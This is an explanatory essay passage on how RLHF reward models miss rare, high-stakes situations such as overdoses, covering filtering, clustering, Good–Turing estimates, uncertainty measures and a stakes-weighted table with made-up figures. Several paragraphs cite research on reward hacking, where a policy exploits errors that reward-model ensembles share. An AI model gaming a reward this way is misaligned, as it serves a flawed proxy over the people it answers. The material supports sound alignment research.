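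Developers can also generate cases. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Cursor also addresses isolated mistakes that barely change the reward for a long task. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training procedure inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, computes what Composer would have done with the reminder, and trains it to do the same without one. A similar method might help with a rare mistake in a conversation, but someone has to notice it first.

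Synthetic conversations have the weaknesses of the model that writes them. Kongsilp had a larger model write thousands of hard-to-read reactions, such as sarcasm and polite disappointment, because real data rarely contained them. Adding more of these examples and applying a stricter rule for accepting approval cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the system mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Yet the larger model misclassified about half of its own sarcastic and politely unhappy examples as approval.

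None of these companies reports how its model would handle rare emergencies without the added material, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

### What the filters remove

Filters can make the shortage worse before annotators see any data. Suppose 0.05% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and a safety filter removes 90% of those but only 1% of the rest. Their share of the remaining data falls to about 0.005%. The conversations that remain are also unrepresentative, because filters most easily detect people who describe their situation plainly.

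Meta's pipeline could filter out some sensitive conversations. It applies safety classifiers when it samples traffic, and it automatically rejects prompts flagged as unsafe during conversations, so those prompts get no ordinary responses to compare. Privacy checks may remove more cases, since people in trouble often mention names, places and medical details. Nie and colleagues don't report how many such conversations the filters remove.

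Pruning and quality filters carry a smaller risk of the same kind. Two questions about a medicine can have similar numerical representations even though one is about a normal dose and the other is about a dose already taken. Dong and colleagues give less weight to edits that their model assigns a low probability, because these are often large pasted blocks, but some may be corrections that would greatly improve the model.

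Developers have good reasons to filter conversations. Users haven't agreed to let annotators read about their worst moments, and training on unfiltered reactions can reward a model for complying with harmful requests. But filtering conversations out of the reward model's training data removes good examples along with bad ones. Unless developers replace them with similar cases from another source, the reward model has to extrapolate from the conversations that passed the filter.

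## Measuring which situations the feedback has missed

A developer can start looking for what traffic and filtering have left out by using a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numerical representations, then counting the labels (comparisons or ratings) in each cluster. Also counting the conversations from the unfiltered log in each cluster shows which clusters have many conversations but hardly any labels.

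The effective number of clusters summarizes these counts. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of labels in cluster i. Ten equally common clusters give an effective number of 10. If ten large clusters each hold 9% of the labels and 1,000 small ones split the remaining 10% equally, there are 1,010 clusters, but the effective number is only about 22.

The effective number can show whether feedback is narrowing from month to month, but it is almost useless for detecting that feedback on one kind of emergency is missing. If one of the 1,000 small clusters covers overdoses and loses all its labels, the effective number falls by less than 0.02.

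The counts also depend on the size of the clusters. Large clusters can mix prompts that need very different answers, such as questions about a normal dose and questions about a dose already taken, while small clusters each contain fewer labels. Even a cluster with 10,000 labels can provide almost no information if the policy gave nearly identical responses to every prompt in it.

### Estimating the traffic that has no labels

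Some traffic belongs to clusters that have no labels. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the share of such traffic at n₁/N, where N is the number of labels and n₁ is the number of clusters with exactly one label. With 100,000 labels and 400 such clusters, the estimate is 0.4%.

To see why this works, suppose a cluster makes up a share p of the traffic. The chance that it is absent from all N labels and then supplies the next prompt is p(1 − p)^N. The chance that it appears exactly once among the N labels is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), which is almost exactly N times as large when p is small. Summing over all clusters, the expected unseen share is therefore about the expected number of clusters that appear exactly once, divided by N.

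The unseen clusters must also be small. A cluster with 0.003% of the traffic would have only a 5% chance of receiving none of the 100,000 labels, so the unseen 0.4% probably consists of more than 100 clusters. In a log of 10 million conversations, these clusters would account for about 40,000 conversations.

The formula assumes that the labels are a random sample of the traffic, but volunteered reactions are not. If people in some situations never react, the estimate describes only the traffic that draws reactions. The formula also counts a cluster as seen after one label, which is far too few to measure anything. Finally, the estimate depends on the size of the clusters, and would be 100% if every prompt formed its own cluster.

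A developer with the full log can list the unlabelled clusters without using the Good–Turing formula. The formula is more useful for estimating, from the log itself, how much of next month's traffic will be of a kind that has never arrived before. This works only if next month's users resemble this month's.

### Finding what the comparisons barely measure

The information matrix H accounts for both prompts and responses, whereas a count of prompts ignores the responses, because each comparison adds to H according to its difference vector z. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue is the amount of information about the reward in that direction. In the example with 9,990 comparisons on brevity and ten on urgent medical advice, the eigenvalues are 2,497.5 and 2.5, and the smaller one belongs to urgent medical advice, the neglected feature. Greedy-First monitors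 the smallest eigenvalue to decide when to start exploring.

For large models, the main obstacle is size. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, explain that H grows with the square of the number of parameters and that computing it takes a full pass over a growing dataset. They therefore compute it only for the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters. The resulting matrix has about 260,000 entries, compared with 64 billion billion for a full eight-billion-parameter model.

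*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, uses a further shortcut from Das and colleagues and drops the factor p(1−p). New comparisons can then be added to H without recomputing the old terms. But lopsided choices count as much as even ones, so a direction can look well measured even when its comparisons provided little information.

*RewardUQ* also adds a small constant to each diagonal entry of H, as Das and colleagues do, so no eigenvalue is zero. An eigenvalue close to that constant means the comparisons have provided almost no information in the direction of its eigenvector.

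A tiny eigenvalue can be harmless. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every difference vector, so its eigenvalue is zero, but no ranking of responses depends on it. With thousands of features, many of the smallest eigenvalues may be of this kind. Eigenvalues also depend on the units, so halving every value of a feature divides its eigenvalue by four without losing any information. The developer therefore has to read pairs of responses that differ in the weakest directions and judge whether the differences matter.

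The standard error √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which active querying uses to choose comparisons, largely avoids these problems because it applies to a particular pair of responses. Take a pair with z = (0.6, 0.8), which differs in both brevity and medical advice. Its standard error is

√(0.36/2,497.5 + 0.64/2.5) ≈ 0.51,

compared with 0.02 for a routine pair that differs only in brevity. If the reward model predicts an even choice for both pairs, the 95% range for the choice probability is 27% to 73% for the first pair and 49% to 51% for the second.

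This calculation needs no new labels, so a developer can run it on every prompt in the log and on prompts written to cover situations missing from the log. It should use the difference vector. *RewardUQ* instead computes a standard error for each response separately and combines the two intervals. Features of the prompt then no longer cancel out, so a pair can look very uncertain even when the data determine which response ranks higher.

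### Comparing reward models trained on the same data

A developer can also look for prompts that the feedback has missed by checking where reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree. Some active querying rules use this disagreement to choose pairs.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on about 50,000 comparisons. A head is the final layer that turns a model's internal representation of a text into a score. On four test sets, the ten scores for the same response had an average variance of more than 4, or a typical spread of about two units of reward. The difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

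These heads are less independent than ten separate reward models would be. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete model, then froze everything below the final layer and added nine more heads. All ten use the same representation, so they can differ only in how they weigh its features.

Some of the spread may also be unrelated to gaps in the data. The heads trained for only half a pass through the comparisons at a low learning rate, so they may have stayed close to their random starting weights. In one of its ensembles, *RewardUQ* penalizes the heads for moving away from their starting weights, to keep them different from one another. The amount of disagreement then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Disagreement may still rank prompts usefully, but it is a poor absolute measure of error.

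### Whether uncertainty predicts error

These signals are useful only if uncertain predictions are wrong more often than confident ones. Some methods assume this. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that the error in the reward is no larger than a function of the measured uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* tested four methods of estimating uncertainty on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was best in every case. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preferences. This fits the idea that uncertainty estimates can be no better than the features they are based on.

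In the two models that *RewardUQ* examined most closely, predicted choice probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than ten percentage points on average. The average error for the upper and lower bounds was below one point. But the measure for the bounds penalizes only those that are too narrow, so a model that gave a range of 0% to 100% for every pair would get a perfect score. Averaging over the benchmark also hides errors on rare prompts, just as average accuracy does.

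The evidence from other settings is mixed. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, report that their Bayesian method was at least as well calibrated as four alternatives, but they tested it on simulated control tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is closer to online training. It calibrated a language-model judge on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Throughout 100 training steps, the judge underrated the policy on average, giving a mean reward four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. However, the tasks had answer keys, which most questions to an assistant lack.

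The evidence is less encouraging for world models, which predict how an environment will change. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared the disagreement among five training runs with the models' errors. The rank correlation was 0.68 in situations that a policy trained for the task would produce, but only 0.03 in situations produced by random actions. Reward models may behave differently, but if they don't, disagreement will be least informative on unfamiliar prompts, where developers most need it.

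Distance from the training data is also an unreliable warning. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) adjusted a reward model to give lower scores to responses it might be overrating, then used it to train a policy to write summaries. The summaries were statistically far from those in the dataset, but the policy generally did as well as or better than policies trained with leading methods that penalize such distance. Treating every unfamiliar response as suspect would have meant rejecting many good summaries.

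### Errors that every model shares

Agreement between models can't rule out an error that they all make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Leaving out constants that depend only on the prompt, write model j's score for a response as q + eⱼ, where q is the response's true quality and eⱼ is the model's error. Suppose instead that the true quality is q + h and each model's error is eⱼ − h. Every score and every disagreement between models stays the same, so the scores alone can't be used to tell whether all the models are wrong by h.

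Shared errors also reduce the value of adding more models. If all the errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, J models are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by the other four.

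Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

One likely source of shared errors is a feature that the representation doesn't encode, such as whether the user has already taken the tablets. H has no row for that feature, so a lack of variation in it doesn't produce a small eigenvalue, and every routine comparison about tablets makes the standard error for an overdose look smaller. If the clustering algorithm uses the same representation, the label counts look sufficient too.

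A feature can also affect the score without being easy to detect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording two responses without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference between them. The reworded responses were hard to distinguish from the originals in the model's raw internal activations, but a different decomposition of those activations separated them.

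Using language models with different earlier training can help, but Afrin and Shihab point to evidence that some failures are common to all of them. A second model's judgement of quality may also be unreliable. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models, the rank correlation between their quality scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. To detect a shared error about overdoses, a developer needs evidence from outside the models, such as a doctor's judgement of the responses.

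### The overlap condition

Causal inference offers a way to state what the feedback would have to contain. Researchers can't learn a drug's effect on pregnant women from records in which no pregnant woman took it, unless they assume that the effect is the same as in other people. The overlap condition rules out such gaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply it to comparisons. For every prompt x, every pair of responses y and y′, and every kind of user c, it requires

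0 < P(x, y, y′ | c) < 1.

Each kind of user must have some chance of judging every pair of responses to every prompt. This is stricter than the earlier coverage conditions, which concern only the responses.

Free text rarely meets the condition, because the number of possible prompts and responses is enormous and often only one person judges any given pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe a weaker version, in which every combination of prompt features and response features must be possible but the exact words needn't recur. Even this is demanding. With 20 topics and ten yes-or-no features per response, there are 20 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 21 million, combinations of a topic and two sets of response features.

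Features that usually occur together are the biggest problem. Questions about work tend to get formal answers, so the data may contain few informal answers to them. If an assistant urges people to get help in every emergency and never does so elsewhere, the data contain no comparison that would show how much users value that advice in either setting.

A linear reward handles missing combinations by assuming that a feature is worth the same wherever it occurs. The two-feature example relies on this assumption, which is often wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing, so a single weight on brevity can't suit both.

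Coverage also depends on which users give the feedback. In another of their examples, medical experts ask more specialized questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. If experts supply nearly all the feedback on such questions, the reward model may learn that technical answers suit the question, when they actually suit the expert. A frightened parent who asks the same thing would then get an answer that is hard to follow, even though the cluster has plenty of labels.

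A developer can't check 21 million combinations but can tabulate a few important ones. For example, a table might count comparisons by urgency, the user's expertise and whether the two responses gave different advice. Empty cells show where the reward model has to extrapolate. However, somebody has to think of the right features to tabulate.

### Testing on prompts from elsewhere

Prompts collected independently of the traffic can expose gaps that the developer didn't think of. Nurses, crisis counsellors and consumer advisers, for example, could write prompts based on situations they have encountered. People then judge which responses are better, both for these prompts and for a sample from traffic, and the developer checks how often the reward model agrees with them on each set. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot model failed after a gap of this kind appeared between user traffic and testers'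 prompts.

A gap may also mean that the collected prompts are harder to judge. Suppose the reward model agrees with people on 75% of comparisons from traffic and 65% from the collected prompts. With 1,000 comparisons in each set, the margin of error on the gap is about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if two people agree with each other 80% of the time on traffic and only 68% on the collected prompts, human disagreement could account for the whole gap. If they agree 80% of the time on both, the gap probably reflects something the reward model hasn't learned.

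Finding no gap is reassuring only about the situations in the collection. People who work for the same company may overlook the same situations as its users, or expect people in danger to describe the problem more clearly than most do.

### Weighting coverage by stakes

A developer who knows which clusters have few labels still has to decide which ones to label first. It is better to rank them by a combination of frequency, uncertainty and how serious an error would be than by frequency or uncertainty alone. Ranking by frequency puts requests about emails ahead of requests about overdoses, and ranking by uncertainty can put an unusual but harmless cluster first.

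The table below does this for five clusters, using made-up traffic shares and error severities. It assumes that 100,000 labels arrive in proportion to traffic, that the labels in each cluster measure a single feature, and that choices are evenly split, so that n labels give a standard error of 2/√n. Severity is how bad an error is relative to a clumsy email. Expected harm is the number of conversations per million multiplied by the standard error and the severity. It is a rough index for setting priorities and doesn't predict injuries.

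| Cluster | Share of traffic | Labels | Standard error | Cost of error | Expected harm | Rank by frequency | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite emails | 20% | 20,000 | 0.014 | 1 | 2,800 | 1 | 4 |
| Recipes | 5% | 5,000 | 0.028 | 1 | 1,400 | 2 | 5 |
| Tax deadlines | 1% | 1,000 | 0.063 | 50 | 32,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Medicine doses | 0.2% | 200 | 0.14 | 500 | 140,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Overdoses | 0.01% | 10 | 0.63 | 10,000 | 630,000 | 5 | 1 |

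Ten more labels on overdoses would lower the index by about 185,000, compared with less than 1 for ten more on emails. If the developer could redistribute the table's 26,210 labels, total expected harm would be lowest with about 32% each on medicine doses and overdoses, 20% on tax deadlines, 11% on emails and 4% on recipes. That split would reduce total expected harm from about 810,000 to 68,000.

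The severity scores are judgements, and the ranking depends on them. If an error about an overdose scored 1,000 instead of 10,000, overdoses would drop to second place, behind medicine doses, but would still rank far above emails. The index also omits errors that the standard error doesn't reflect, and it has no row for situations without a cluster. A developer could add such situations by hand, with a guessed share and a deliberately high uncertainty.

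A high expected harm is a reason to check the assistant's answers before buying more labels, because the policy may respond well even where its reward model is uncertain. In this example, only 100 of a million conversations are about overdoses, so a clinician could review the answers to all of them or, if privacy rules prevent that, to 100 realistic substitutes.
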